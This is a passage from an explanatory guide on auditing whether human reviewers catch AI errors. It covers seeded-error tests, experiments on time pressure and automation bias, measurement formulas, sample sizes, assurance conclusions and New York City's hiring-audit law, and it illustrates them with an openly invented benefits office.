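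The agreement should rule out using the results for discipline, because a low score may just be bad luck. Some airports do reward or penalise staff according to their TIP scores, and EU rules require extra training for screeners who score below a threshold, but those scores can rest on hundreds of events. With ten seeds per reviewer, reliability would be only about 0.19 if the airport's figures carried over, so roughly four-fifths of the variation in scores would be chance. Even if all ten reviewers had the same true detection rate of 40%, the lowest scorer would typically catch one or two seeds and the highest six or seven.

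Punishing reviewers would also spoil the test, because it would give them a reason to tell each other what seeded errors look like, or to override anything odd and let someone else sort it out.

Claimants have interests too, so an office can't ignore signs that a reviewer is missing nearly every error. It can have a colleague recheck that reviewer's refusals while it gathers more evidence and offers help. This protects claimants immediately without treating an unreliable score as proof of incompetence.

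The test ends with a private debrief, in which the auditor goes through each reviewer's seeds with them, including the ones they caught, and explains that the claimants were invented and nobody suffered from a miss. The airport also discussed each covert test with the screeners involved, then reassessed how difficult it had been. Reviewers can find faults in the seeds that two caseworkers overlooked. If someone confirmed a "wrong" refusal because of a rule the caseworkers had forgotten, the auditor should remove that seed for everyone and recalculate the results.

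## Comparing review with and without time pressure

Suppose the seeded errors show that the invented office's reviewers catch 40% of wrong recommendations at three minutes a claim. The office then has to choose between hiring more people and redesigning the screen, but that figure doesn't show which would work better. Comparing busy days with quiet ones in the log won't show which either, because the claims may also differ between those days. The auditor needs an experiment that randomly assigns reviewers to different working conditions.

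### The conditions to compare

The office could compare its normal pace of 120 claims a day with a slower pace of 45, which allows eight minutes for a full check of each claim. Setting a daily load is more realistic than putting a countdown on each claim, because reviewers can still choose which claims to spend longer on.

At each pace, the auditor can try three versions of the screen. In the first, reviewers see the AI's recommendation straight away, as they do now. In the second, they record a provisional decision before the recommendation appears. In the third, they get no recommendation at all, like one of the groups in the Joint Research Centre's hiring experiment. Those reviewers have nothing to override, so the auditor counts how many seeded claims they decide correctly. For everyone else, that figure is the same as the detection rate. Invented results might look like this:

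| Seeded claims decided correctly | No AI | AI first | Own decision first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three minutes per claim | 60% | 40% | 46% |
| Eight minutes per claim | 70% | 60% | 62% |

With the current screen, reviewers given a wrong recommendation score 40% at three minutes and 60% at eight. The column without AI helps explain why. A wrong recommendation lowers scores by 20 points at three minutes but only ten at eight, so it misleads reviewers more when they have less time. If reviewers without AI had also scored 40% at three minutes, the claims would be too hard to decide that fast, and a new screen wouldn't help much.

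The auditor also has to score ordinary claims, because an office that dropped the AI would lose its correct recommendations, which are 95% of the total.

### Who works at which pace

Having all ten reviewers work at both the slow and the normal pace, with a random draw deciding which pace each starts with, is better than assigning five to each. Each person's general carefulness then affects both sides of the comparison equally. With only five reviewers at each pace, one unusually careful reviewer can skew the result. The clustering correction from the seeded-error test implies that, if ρ is 0.1, five reviewers can never supply more information than 50 independent claims (5 ÷ 0.1), however many seeds each of them gets.

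The drawback is that habits carry over. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, had 159 people solve logic puzzles in which they prescribed medicines to sick aliens. They worked in four five-minute blocks, alternately with and without a timer. Their behaviour changed when the timer was introduced, then stayed much the same even when it was removed. The office's reviewers are used to three minutes a claim, so they may keep skimming for their first few days at the slower pace. The auditor can leave out the first week at each pace and check whether detection is still rising in the second week.

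It might seem more efficient to switch the AI on and off at random from one claim to the next. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, show that this can give the wrong answer, because using an AI changes how people decide without it. Suppose reviewers who have never used the AI decide 90% of claims correctly. On their first day with it they reach 94%, after three months they are down to 89%, and if someone then takes it away they manage 86%. Wang and Baiocchi would separate four effects:

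- The immediate effect of getting the AI is +4 points (94 − 90).
- The habituation effect of growing used to it is −5 points (89 − 94).
- The global effect, which is the sum of those two, is −1 point (89 − 90).
- The skilling effect, which shows up when people lose the AI, is −4 points (86 − 90).

A one-day trial would show a benefit of four percentage points. A trial in the third month that switched the AI on and off between claims would show a benefit of about three points, with roughly 89% when the AI was on and 86% when it was off, even though the office would have done slightly better if it had never used the AI.

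To estimate all four effects, Wang and Baiocchi propose that some people have the AI throughout, some never have it, and the rest gain or lose it on staggered dates. The invented office's ten reviewers are too few for that design, so it would have to work with other offices or study only pace. Wang and Baiocchi also found that only 51 of the 274 studies they reviewed dealt with changes in behaviour over repeated use.

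### Choosing the outcome before seeing the results

An experiment with pathologists illustrates how much a study's conclusions can depend on which outcome it measures. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with advice from a real AI, which was highly accurate on about half of the images. On average, their estimates were more accurate with the AI.

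But one common genetic test needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so it matters whether an estimate falls on the correct side of that threshold. The experts followed the AI across the threshold 67 times, which corrected a mistake in 29 cases and turned a correct judgement into a wrong one in 38. Anyone who chose the outcome measure after seeing the results could have reported either that the AI helped or that following it did more harm than good.

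Those 38 cases are the purest measure of automation bias, because the person had the right answer and gave it up. Rosbach and colleagues divide them by all 560 estimates made with AI, which gives 7%. That figure depends heavily on how often the AI happens to be wrong. An auditor should use a narrower denominator:

Overturn rate = correct first judgements reversed after wrong advice ÷ all correct first judgements followed by wrong advice

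In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) asked 129 people whether two photographs showed the same person, both before and after revealing the answer of a simulated facial recognition system. People gave up a correct answer for the system's wrong one 138 times. This behaviour can look negligible or alarming, depending on which decisions are counted. It occurred in 1.4% of all 10,062 decisions and in 18% of the 774 in which the system was wrong. Among cases where the system was wrong and people had first been right, the rate was between 31% and 45%, depending on how long they had seen the faces.

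People also change their minds without advice, so some of the pathologists' 38 reversals may be ordinary inconsistency. The study didn't measure this, because nobody repeated the task without AI two weeks later. The office's auditor can check for it by asking for a second decision on some claims without showing a recommendation in between.

When the answer is a number, researchers often use the weight of advice:

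Weight of advice = (final − initial) ÷ (advice − initial)

Suppose a reviewer estimates a claimant's monthly income at 900 euros, the AI estimates 1,300 and the reviewer settles on 1,100. The weight given to the advice is 200 ÷ 400, or 0.5. It would be 0 if the reviewer ignored the advice and 1 if they adopted it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), which reanalysed the pathology data, reports that people typically move about 30% of the way towards advice. Moving halfway is generally sensible if the advice is well meant and independent of one's own estimate.

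The measure has some awkward properties. It is undefined if the first estimate equals the advice, because the formula then divides by zero. It turns negative if someone moves away from the advice, and many researchers change such values to 0, which can hide distrust. Another version uses the size of each change and ignores its direction:

|final − initial| ÷ (|final − advice| + |final − initial|)

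This version always lies between 0 and 1 when it is defined, but a reviewer who dropped from 900 to 700 after seeing the AI's 1,300 would score 0.25 and appear to have followed the advice a little, despite moving away from it. Neither version measures whether the advice was right, so an auditor should report the weight separately for right and wrong advice and use it as a supplement to the overturn rate.

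Before the experiment starts, the auditor should write down the main outcome, the main comparison and the rules for excluding data, and give a dated copy to someone outside the office. For the invented office, the main outcome would be the detection rate for seeded errors. The second should be the false override rate, because extra time might just make reviewers more suspicious of everything. The auditor can use d′ to help check for this. Anyone who grades written answers shouldn't know which group produced them. *Trust or Verify?*, the registered plan for a trial of doctors using ChatGPT, includes this precaution.

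### How many seeded claims are enough

Suppose the office would consider slower reviews worth paying for if they raised detection from 40% to 60%. With p₁ and p₂ as the two rates and p̄ as their average, the number of seeds needed at each pace is:

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5% if pace makes no difference. The 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance (its power) of detecting a true rise of this size. For 40% and 60%, the formula gives (1.386 + 0.582)² ÷ 0.04, or about 97 seeded claims at each pace. Ten per reviewer at each pace would be enough if all ten reviewers work at both paces and gain about equally from the extra time.

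Clustering raises the number of seeds needed if different people work at each pace. With ρ at 0.1 and 20 reviewers in each group, each reviewer would need nine seeds, or 180 per group. Smaller improvements also take more seeds to detect, with a rise from 40% to 50% requiring nearly 390 per group before adjusting for clustering.

The slow pace takes much longer to test. At 450 claims a day, the team would see only nine seeds a day if seeds stayed at 2% of claims. Reaching 100 seeds would take just over 11 working days, compared with a little over four at the normal pace, and other staff would have to handle the remaining 750 claims a day. The auditor shouldn't save time by planting 24 seeds among the 450, because that would raise the share of wrong recommendations to about 10%, and reviewers might catch more of them simply because they were more common.

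Finding out whether time pressure makes people more vulnerable to wrong advice takes far more data. In the invented table, performance under time pressure falls by 10 points without AI and 20 points with it. To detect the ten-point difference between those two drops, the auditor would need about 730 seeded claims in each of the four groups, or nearly 3,000 in total. Most published experiments are too small for this, so a finding that time pressure "did not increase automation bias" may only mean that the researchers couldn't have detected an increase.

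The test items also have to be hard enough that people can do better with advice than without it. Hua and colleagues ran their experiment twice because people in the first version did so well unaided that the advice could hardly help them.

### What happened under time limits

In their second experiment, Swaroop and colleagues avoided the problem of lasting habits by assigning 316 people to work either with timers or without them for the whole 20 minutes. Under time pressure, people over-relied on the AI more often when they saw its recommendation first than when they saw it later or got a mixture, and they answered faster. Those differences did not appear without timers. The participants solved puzzles with all the rules on screen, so the result may not carry over to professionals with incomplete files.

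The pathologists had ten seconds per image for half of their images. They gave up a correct judgement after wrong advice in 19 of 280 estimates with the countdown and in 19 of 280 without it. With numbers this small, the true rate under pressure could be about four percentage points higher or lower. Reliance on the AI increased under pressure from 0.49 to 0.55 on the version of the measure that ignores direction. When wrong advice overturned a correct judgement, the final estimates were also further from the truth under pressure, by 28 points instead of 19. Rosbach and colleagues take this as a sign that time pressure makes automation bias more severe but not more frequent. The reliance result is reasonably solid, but the nine-point gap in error could be chance, since it compares two groups of only 19 widely scattered errors.

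Hua and colleagues showed people each pair of faces for two, five or ten seconds. People answered, saw the system's answer and then made a final decision, with no time limit on responding. They changed their answers on 17.7% of pairs shown for two seconds and 14.8% of pairs shown for ten. The higher rate doesn't necessarily mean they trusted the system more, because their first answers were less accurate after the shorter viewing and so differed more often from those of a system that was right 92% of the time.

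When the system was wrong, accuracy fell by 44% of its initial level at two seconds, 45% at five and 31% at ten. The differences between these falls weren't statistically significant, but the system made only two mistakes at each speed, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

Interviews suggest one reason hurried people might check less. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) said that under time pressure they prioritized finishing the task over understanding how the AI had produced its output. Some deliberately handed work over to the AI, while others noticed only later that they had stopped checking. These two cases would be hard to tell apart in a decision log.

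### Why some people rely less when they are in a hurry

Rosbach and colleagues cite luggage-screening experiments by Rieger and Manzey in which people relied less on an automated aid when time was short, whereas other experiments found that people relied on it more. Three differences between the experiments probably explain most of the conflict.

The effect of time pressure depends partly on how accurate the aid is compared with the person. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, gave 45 novices either five or ten seconds to find a gun or knife in an X-ray image. They were right 83.7% of the time with five seconds and 90.4% with ten. The aid was right 85% of the time, so people with ten seconds had little to gain from it, and overall it made people less accurate. When the aid is better, following it more often under time pressure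 can help. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes an earlier experiment in which people with plenty of time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have alone. People under time pressure followed it and did at least as well.

Swaroop and colleagues cite a study in which people made a decision before seeing the AI's advice. Time pressure could raise or lower their reliance on the advice, depending on the task and on when the pressure started. People who have time to form an opinion but not to consider the advice may well keep their first answer, while people who are rushed earlier may have no opinion to defend.

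Finally, "reliance" can mean how far people shift a numerical estimate, how often they change their answer, or how often they end up agreeing with the aid. Time pressure could raise one of these measures and lower another.

*Offloading Score* (2026) proposes a measure of how much programmers rely on AI and tests it by giving 20 people one hour and another 20 people four hours to build web applications. The test assumes that the shorter limit increases reliance, so a higher score in the one-hour group would support the measure but wouldn't be new evidence about time pressure.

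An auditor needs to distinguish between following good advice and following bad advice. In a later experiment with simulated medical images, Rieger and Manzey's *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support* found that time pressure made people worse at finding targets, but not when they had a highly reliable aid. People searched less of the image under time pressure and also when they had the aid, and people working with the aid still did worse than the aid alone. The invented office's AI is right 95% of the time, so hurried reviewers could become more accurate overall by agreeing with it more, even while catching fewer of its 60 daily mistakes.

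### When people speed up without a time limit

An AI can shorten reviews even when nobody sets a time limit. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) had three radiologists assess mammograms from 758 women, half of whom had cancer. Two radiologists read each case separately, and if either saw something suspicious, two of the three discussed whether to recall the woman. The radiologists first worked without AI, then repeated the process six weeks later with a commercial AI system that marked and scored suspicious areas.

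With AI, the readers' average reading time fell from 21 seconds to 13. The share of cancers they caught fell from 81% to 75%, while the share of healthy women they correctly cleared rose from 67% to 86%. They missed 39 cancers that they had found without AI and found 16 that they had missed without it, so they caught 23 fewer overall. They also recalled 71 fewer healthy women.

The missed cancers should not be blamed on the eight seconds saved. The AI's threshold for marking a case suited ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, and it made the radiologists more reluctant to recall women. The session with AI always came second, so practice could also have made them faster. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues also mention an earlier study in which reading took longer with AI, 72 seconds instead of 63. Even so, if review times fall after an office introduces an AI, managers may treat the time saved as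 spare capacity and cut staff, so the auditor should test detection first.

Radiologists can read less without getting worse results. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes MASAI, a Swedish trial of nearly 106,000 women. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading, and the reading workload fell by 44%. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common with AI. This is much stronger evidence than a reader study because the researchers followed up real patients. But MASAI tested a whole screening arrangement, so it doesn't establish how often radiologists catch the AI's mistakes or how they would cope with less time for each image.

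### Deciding before seeing the AI

The best-known remedy for overreliance on AI is to ask people for their own answer before they see the AI's. Researchers call this cognitive forcing. The idea is that people who have already formed an opinion will treat the AI's answer as a second opinion.

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested 48 people it describes as physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Each listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified them as normal or abnormal. Half saw the AI's answer first, and half gave their own answer first. The researchers registered their plan and chose the sample size in advance. They told participants that the AI was 96% accurate, but set it to be correct in 90% of the first ten cases, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third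 ten and none of the last ten.

Accuracy after seeing the advice fell from 81% in the first ten cases to 58% in the last ten. Deciding first did not help overall. In the last ten cases, where every recommendation was wrong, participants who decided first were right only 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's advice first. The initial answers of those who decided first hadn't become less accurate, which means many abandoned a correct answer. Their confidence in themselves fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Only six of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards that the system had become less reliable, and even when asked directly, just 18 said they had noticed.

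Participants in this experiment had no time limit and could replay each recording as often as they liked. The AI also got worse in the same order for everyone, and in the last ten cases the picture on the screen came from a different recording than the sound, so it is unclear which of these produced the final result. The experiment still seriously weakens the case for having people decide before they see the AI's answer as a safeguard. Hua's participants all decided first too, and they still gave up many correct answers.

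There is some evidence that, when time is short, people do better if they judge a case before seeing the AI's answer. Swaroop's participants relied too much on the AI under time pressure mainly when they saw its answer first. An exploratory analysis suggested that people who tend to over-rely become more accurate if they have to answer first, because it slows them down. In Rieger and Manzey's luggage-screening experiments, the aid offset the harm from time pressure only when its advice came after people had inspected the bag themselves.

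Deciding first therefore seems worth trying, but it probably does more to make reviewers look at the evidence than to stop them from being swayed by a confident wrong answer afterwards. At three minutes a claim, it could also become a formality, with reviewers clicking "grant" just to reveal the recommendation. If so, the log should show provisional decisions that took a few seconds and were nearly all the same. If reviewers take the step seriously, the office gains a record of their unaided judgement on every claim, and an auditor can use it to calculate the overturn rate without another experiment.

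### Explanations and warnings

A good explanation can help people judge advice, but it takes time to read. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft had people accept or reject automated advice about which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission, after either 12 or 25 seconds. More information about the advice made people's decisions more accurate, but it did not offset the accuracy they lost under the shorter limit. The puzzle-solvers who over-relied on the AI when hurried also had an explanation with each recommendation.

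Warnings about particular cases look more promising because they are quick to read. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, three of which contained serious errors inserted deliberately. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than doctors without these cues (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

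The trial didn't compare different time limits. Doctors also got both cues together, so we can't tell which one worked. If the other models make the same mistake as ChatGPT, a doctor will see a green light beside a wrong answer and have even less reason to check it. Before relying on such a warning, the invented office should find out how many of the AI's 40 known mistakes and how many of its correct recommendations the warning would have flagged.

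### Experience and training

Experience offers limited protection. In the mammogram experiment with 27 radiologists that EDPS describes, *Automation Bias in Mammography*, everyone first read ten images with correct suggestions, which gave them a reason to trust the supposed AI. They then read 40 more, some with a wrong suggestion. Sánchez's review reports how often each group chose the right category:

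| Experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions about twice as often as the least experienced, but when the suggestion was wrong, they still made errors more than half the time. All the readings came with a suggestion, so the results don't show how many of the same images the radiologists would have got right alone. Part of each group's drop in accuracy when the suggestion was wrong may come from the loss of correct advice.

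According to Sánchez, wrong advice from a language model misled the doctors in *Trust or Verify?* even though they had training in AI literacy. The trial's plan lists 50 doctors randomised into two groups. One group saw unaltered recommendations from ChatGPT, and the other saw some with deliberate errors. The gap between their scores is not a reliable measure of automation bias, because neither group worked without AI. Suppose doctors score 85% with correct advice and 73% with flawed advice. If they would have scored 73% alone, the flawed advice did no net harm and they only missed out on help, but if they would have scored 85% alone, it lowered their score by the full 12 points. Sánchez treats a finding as no more than a "signal" if the trial lacks the comparison needed to support it, and concludes that the evidence doesn't establish how large such effects are.

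General courses about AI therefore don't seem to be enough. Training on a system's actual mistakes could work better, but none of these experiments tested it under time pressure. The office could run that test with little effort by showing half of its reviewers 20 real errors, then comparing how many planted errors each half catches. The planted errors should include kinds that the training left out, because people who learn to look for one kind may pay less attention to others.

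### A second reader

The breast-screening radiologists missed cancers even though two of them read every case and discussed anything suspicious. The second reader didn't know what the first had decided, but both saw the AI's marks, so the same wrong mark could mislead them both. They never discussed cases that neither had flagged. An office that wants a second reader to catch such errors should hide both the first reviewer's decision and the AI's recommendation from that reader.

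That protection takes time, which the office lacks. A second three-minute review of all 240 daily refusals would take 720 of the team's 3,600 minutes, or the working time of two of its ten reviewers. The time for each first review would fall from three minutes to two minutes and 24 seconds. The office can use the same seeded claims to test whether the second review prevents more wrongful refusals than the 36-second cut to first reviews causes.

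## Weighing the evidence, reporting a conclusion and retesting after changes

The invented office's auditor now has the written procedure, the decision logs, notes from sitting with reviewers, and results from 100 seeded errors and from an experiment on pace. The office needs one conclusion it can act on, so the auditor must decide which evidence to believe and whether the failure is serious enough to matter.

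### When the evidence conflicts

Suppose a manager states in writing that reviewers open every required document, but the log shows they do so for only 40% of claims. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (IAASB, 2013), the accountancy profession's general standard for assurance work outside financial accounts, requires an auditor who finds that two sources disagree to work out what further checks would settle the matter and whether the disagreement affects other parts of the audit. The auditor would check the log against a few test claims. If the log is accurate, the auditor should reconsider everything else that depends on the manager's word.

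Which source should prevail depends on the question:

| Evidence | Best guide to | How it tends to mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | What reviewers must do and may do | They describe better practice than exists |
| Logs | What reviewers opened and decided | They count idle time as review |
| Observation and interviews | Why people skip steps | People take more care when someone is watching |
| Seeded errors | Whether reviewers catch known mistakes at normal speed | Easy seeds or alert staff raise the rate |
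| Blind second review | How many real errors get through | Missed errors are rare, so estimates are imprecise |
| Experiments | What would improve detection | New working conditions may not last |

Documents alone can prove that human oversight fails, but not that it works. A memo forbidding overrides shows that reviewers lack authority, but even an approval record may not show what the reviewer considered, as the commentary on Mondaq points out.

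The direction of the likely error also matters. The office's reviewers knew that test claims were coming, which should have made them more careful, yet they caught only 40%, so the low figure is more convincing. If they had caught 95%, the auditor would have had to consider whether the warning explained the high figure.

At a workshop reported in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), Laura Weidinger of Google DeepMind recommended validating findings with several different kinds of assessment. The office measured a detection rate of 40% with seeded errors and 41% with blind second review. Because the two methods have different weaknesses, their agreement is strong evidence. Agreement between a policy and a training record is much weaker evidence if the same manager wrote both.

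### Reasonable and limited assurance

The auditor and the office should agree at the start on how much confidence the report will offer. For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low, then states the conclusion positively, for example that reviewers met the criterion. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk and reports only whether the auditor found anything that suggests a failure.

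"Nothing came to our attention" can sound like a pass, even though the auditor may have checked very little. The IAASB therefore requires auditors to tell readers that limited assurance is substantially lower than reasonable assurance. An auditor who finds signs of a serious failure must investigate until they can confirm it or rule it out.

In the invented office, a limited engagement might consist of reading the procedure, interviewing managers and analysing the log. Reasonable assurance about how well reviewers catch errors would require seeded errors or a blind second review, because only these methods measure that.

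One report can combine reasonable and limited assurance, as a specimen in IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Illustrative Reports* (2025) does. The office might want reasonable assurance about detection and limited assurance about false overrides. The auditor found three false overrides in 300 correct recommendations, or 1%. That is within the office's 2% limit, but the confidence interval extends to 2.9%. The auditor could report that nothing suggested a breach, but not that the office had met the limit.

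### How large a failure has to be

A failure is material if it could change what readers of the report decide to do. The office's criterion requires reviewers to override 90% of wrong recommendations. Before the test, the office and the auditor also agreed that a rate below 80% would be a material failure. With 60 wrong recommendations a day, reviewers would let six through at 90% and 12 through at 80%, so the office has decided to tolerate up to six more errors a day than its criterion allows.

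A test with 100 seeds can't pin the rate down exactly, so they should also agree on how to read the result:

| Seeds caught out of 100 | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 88 or more | Entirely above 80% | Reviewers meet the minimum |
| 73 to 87 | Includes 80% | Unclear, so plant more seeds |
| 72 or fewer | Entirely below 80% | Reviewers miss the minimum |

Without this rule, the office could call 81 catches a pass and a critic could call 79 a failure, although the two results are practically the same.

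A single percentage can also hide a material failure. If reviewers caught all 45 wrongful grants but only seven of the 15 wrongful refusals, the overall catch rate would be 87%, and eight people a day would still wrongly lose a benefit. A separate minimum catch rate for refusals would reveal this. Smaller problems can be material in combination, so IAASB has auditors list all but the clearly trivial ones and consider their combined effect.

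An auditor gives an unqualified conclusion if the office meets the criteria in all material respects. The conclusion is qualified if a material failure is confined to one part of the work, such as when reviewers meet the criterion "except for claims that require a medical certificate". It is adverse if a material failure is too widespread to describe fairly as an exception. If the office withholds the logs and the auditor can't get enough evidence elsewhere, the auditor may have to disclaim (decline to give) a conclusion.

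The result for the invented office is adverse. Reviewers caught 70% of the easy seeds, 38% of the medium ones and 13% of the hard ones, so the problem affects more than one kind of claim.

### A specimen finding

The finding for the invented office might read:

> Under the audit criterion, reviewers should override at least 90% of wrong recommendations at a normal load of 120 claims in a six-hour day. A rate below the agreed minimum of 80% is material. Reviewers overrode 40 of 100 seeded errors (95% interval 31% to 50%), and a blind second review of ordinary claims put the detection rate at 41%. The rate for wrongful refusals comes from only 25 seeds and could be anywhere from 23% to 59%. In 42 of the 60 misses, the reviewer had not opened the document that showed the error. Reviewers have three minutes per claim, and a full check takes eight. With eight minutes, they caught 60%, so lack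 of time explains only part of the shortfall. Reviewers confirm about nine wrongful refusals a day, though the true number could be as low as four or as high as 17. The conclusion is adverse because, in the auditor's opinion, human review did not operate effectively during the test period.

The range of four to 17 reflects uncertainty about both how many wrongful refusals the AI recommends and how many of them reviewers catch. It excludes any wrongful refusals that reviewers cause by overturning correct grants.

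Recommendations belong in a separate part of the report, so that a promise to improve doesn't soften the conclusion. Lam and colleagues would let the organisation read the report before publication, but only to point out factual errors or important omissions.

### Choosing a correction

Hiring more reviewers so that each checks fewer claims would probably not be enough. The office would need 17 more people to allow eight minutes for every claim, and its experiment suggests that reviewers with that much time would still catch only 60% of errors, which is below the minimum.

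The office could instead protect the full eight minutes for the 450 claims its present team can check properly. This makes sense if it can tell in advance where mistakes do the most harm. Suppose it checks all 240 recommended refusals and 210 randomly chosen grants, and reviewers catch 60% of the errors in them. The other 750 grants take effect unchecked:

| Per day | All 1,200 at three minutes | 450 at eight minutes |
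|---|---|---|
| Claims that nobody checks | 0 | 750 |
| Wrongful refusals that get through | 9 | 6 |
| Wrongful grants that get through | 27 | 39 |
| Total errors that get through | 36 | 45 |

The total gets worse, but three fewer people a day wrongly lose a benefit. The change reduces harm overall if one wrongful refusal is worse than about four wrongful grants (12 ÷ 3). The office would also need legal authority to decide 750 claims a day automatically, and it would have to stop telling the public that a person reviews every claim.

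A second reader is most useful for a small number of serious cases. If two readers each caught 60% of errors and their misses were independent, together they would catch 84%, which is above the 80% minimum. In practice they would probably catch fewer. Two full checks of all 240 refusals would take 3,840 minutes, more than the team has in a day. The office might manage two full checks for the 100 refusals that affect people with no other income, which would leave about 1.8 minutes for each of the other 1,100 claims.

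Improving the AI may help more than any of these. If its errors fell from 60 to 30 a day, 18 would get through at the present 40% detection rate. Reviewers would have to catch 70% of the present AI's errors to get the same result. The office should consider improving the AI first if it keeps making a few recognisable mistakes, or if its errors don't show in the file at all. The office would then have to retest the reviewers, since people tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare.

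Suspension is appropriate when serious harm continues and no other measure can reduce it quickly. But the office has to compare the current error rate with the rate it would expect without the AI. About 47 decisions a day, or 3.9%, are wrong after review. If hurried staff working alone would get more than that wrong, suspending the AI would increase the number of wrong decisions. The office could instead suspend only the refusal recommendations and have people decide those claims from the documents.

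None of these options helps people the office has already refused. Reviewers confirm more than 4,600 refusals a month, and rechecking one month's worth at eight minutes each would take one person over 100 working days. The office could start with claimants who have no other income.

### When to test again

An audit describes the system and the team that the auditor tested. The Mondaq commentary suggests that a material change in the model, the data, the use or the system's autonomy should trigger a new evaluation. For the invented office, the triggers might be:

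| Trigger | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| The supplier updates the model, or the office changes the screen | The fixed set of claims before release, then seeded errors |
| The load stays above 135 claims per reviewer per day for two weeks | Seeded errors at the new pace |
| Three of the ten reviewers are new within six months | Seeded errors |
| The benefit rules change | A new sample of AI outputs, then seeded errors |
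| Reviewers catch 16 or fewer of 25 monthly seeds | The full test |

These thresholds are judgements, but the office can calculate how often the last one would be triggered. Suppose a correction has raised the detection rate to 80%, and the office plants 25 seeds a month with the agreement of staff representatives. If the rate stays at 80%, reviewers will catch 16 or fewer about 5% of the time, which means a false alarm roughly every 21 months. If the rate drops to 60%, the chance of triggering the threshold is 73% in any month and 93% within two. With only ten seeds a month, the office would either miss more declines or raise more false alarms.

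The office should also retest once a year even if nothing seems to have changed, since suppliers don't always announce updates. Each retest needs new seeds of similar difficulty.

### New York's hiring audits

New York City's experience shows what can go wrong when a law requires audits but leaves much of their content open. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated hiring tools have had to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a summary of the audit. The auditor compares how often people of different sexes and races advance. The auditor can't have helped build or use the tool, and can't have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor.

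In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected 116 of these audits. In 53% of them, at least one group advanced at less than four-fifths of the rate of the comparison group. The law sets no pass mark, so these results did not require any action. One auditor still awarded passes, even where information on race or sex was missing for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

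Missing information can greatly change the result. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, a ratio of 0.8. If another 25 applicants didn't give their sex and all were women, the women's rate could be from 32% to 52%, depending on how many of them advanced, and the ratio from 0.64 to 1.04. Using this kind of worst case, Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants resembled the rest, the share was 28%.

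Some audits used invented data, including scores from a random number generator. Others pooled data from several employers, so readers couldn't tell how the tool worked at the company that published the audit. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that different ways of building test data can produce very different results, and that an auditor needs at least enough access to run cases through the system. Audits were also hard to compare across years because they often lacked a version number and some employers replaced the old report at the same web address.

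The law also applies only if the employer relies on a tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule human judgement. An employer that believes its recruiters weigh the score alongside everything else can therefore conclude that it needs no audit, and nobody tests whether the recruiters really weigh it that way. The title of *Null Compliance* (2024) refers to the result, which is that a missing audit doesn't prove that an employer broke the law.

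### A public audit office checks the checkers

The New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, examined how the city enforced this law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes the results, published in December 2025. The city agency had reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. If all 17 were real and included the one the agency found, the agency detected about 6% of them.

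The agency had a formal workbook for these reviews but didn't use it. The Comptroller's staff also called the city's hotline with test complaints, and 75% of the calls never reached the right agency. Reading the procedures alone would not have revealed either failure. The agency agreed to carry out most of the recommendations.

The same office had earlier looked at the city's own algorithms and concluded that the city had no effective framework for governing AI and that agencies had developed "ad hoc and incomplete" approaches, according to City & State New York (2023). It later criticised the city for relying on agencies to report which AI tools they use, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026). The city replied that its latest annual report had listed a record number of tools. That may mean better reporting, but an auditor would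 want to search purchasing records for tools that agencies left out.

### Independence, access and payment

Unlike a public audit office, a private auditor usually depends on fees from the body it examines and may hope for more work. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) asks whether an accounting firm that audits a large platform's finances would hesitate to publish a negative report on its algorithms. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which concerns the leading AI developers, recommends that payment never depend on the result. It also proposes public registers of conflicts of interest, limits on selling other services to the same client and waiting periods for staff who move between auditor and client.

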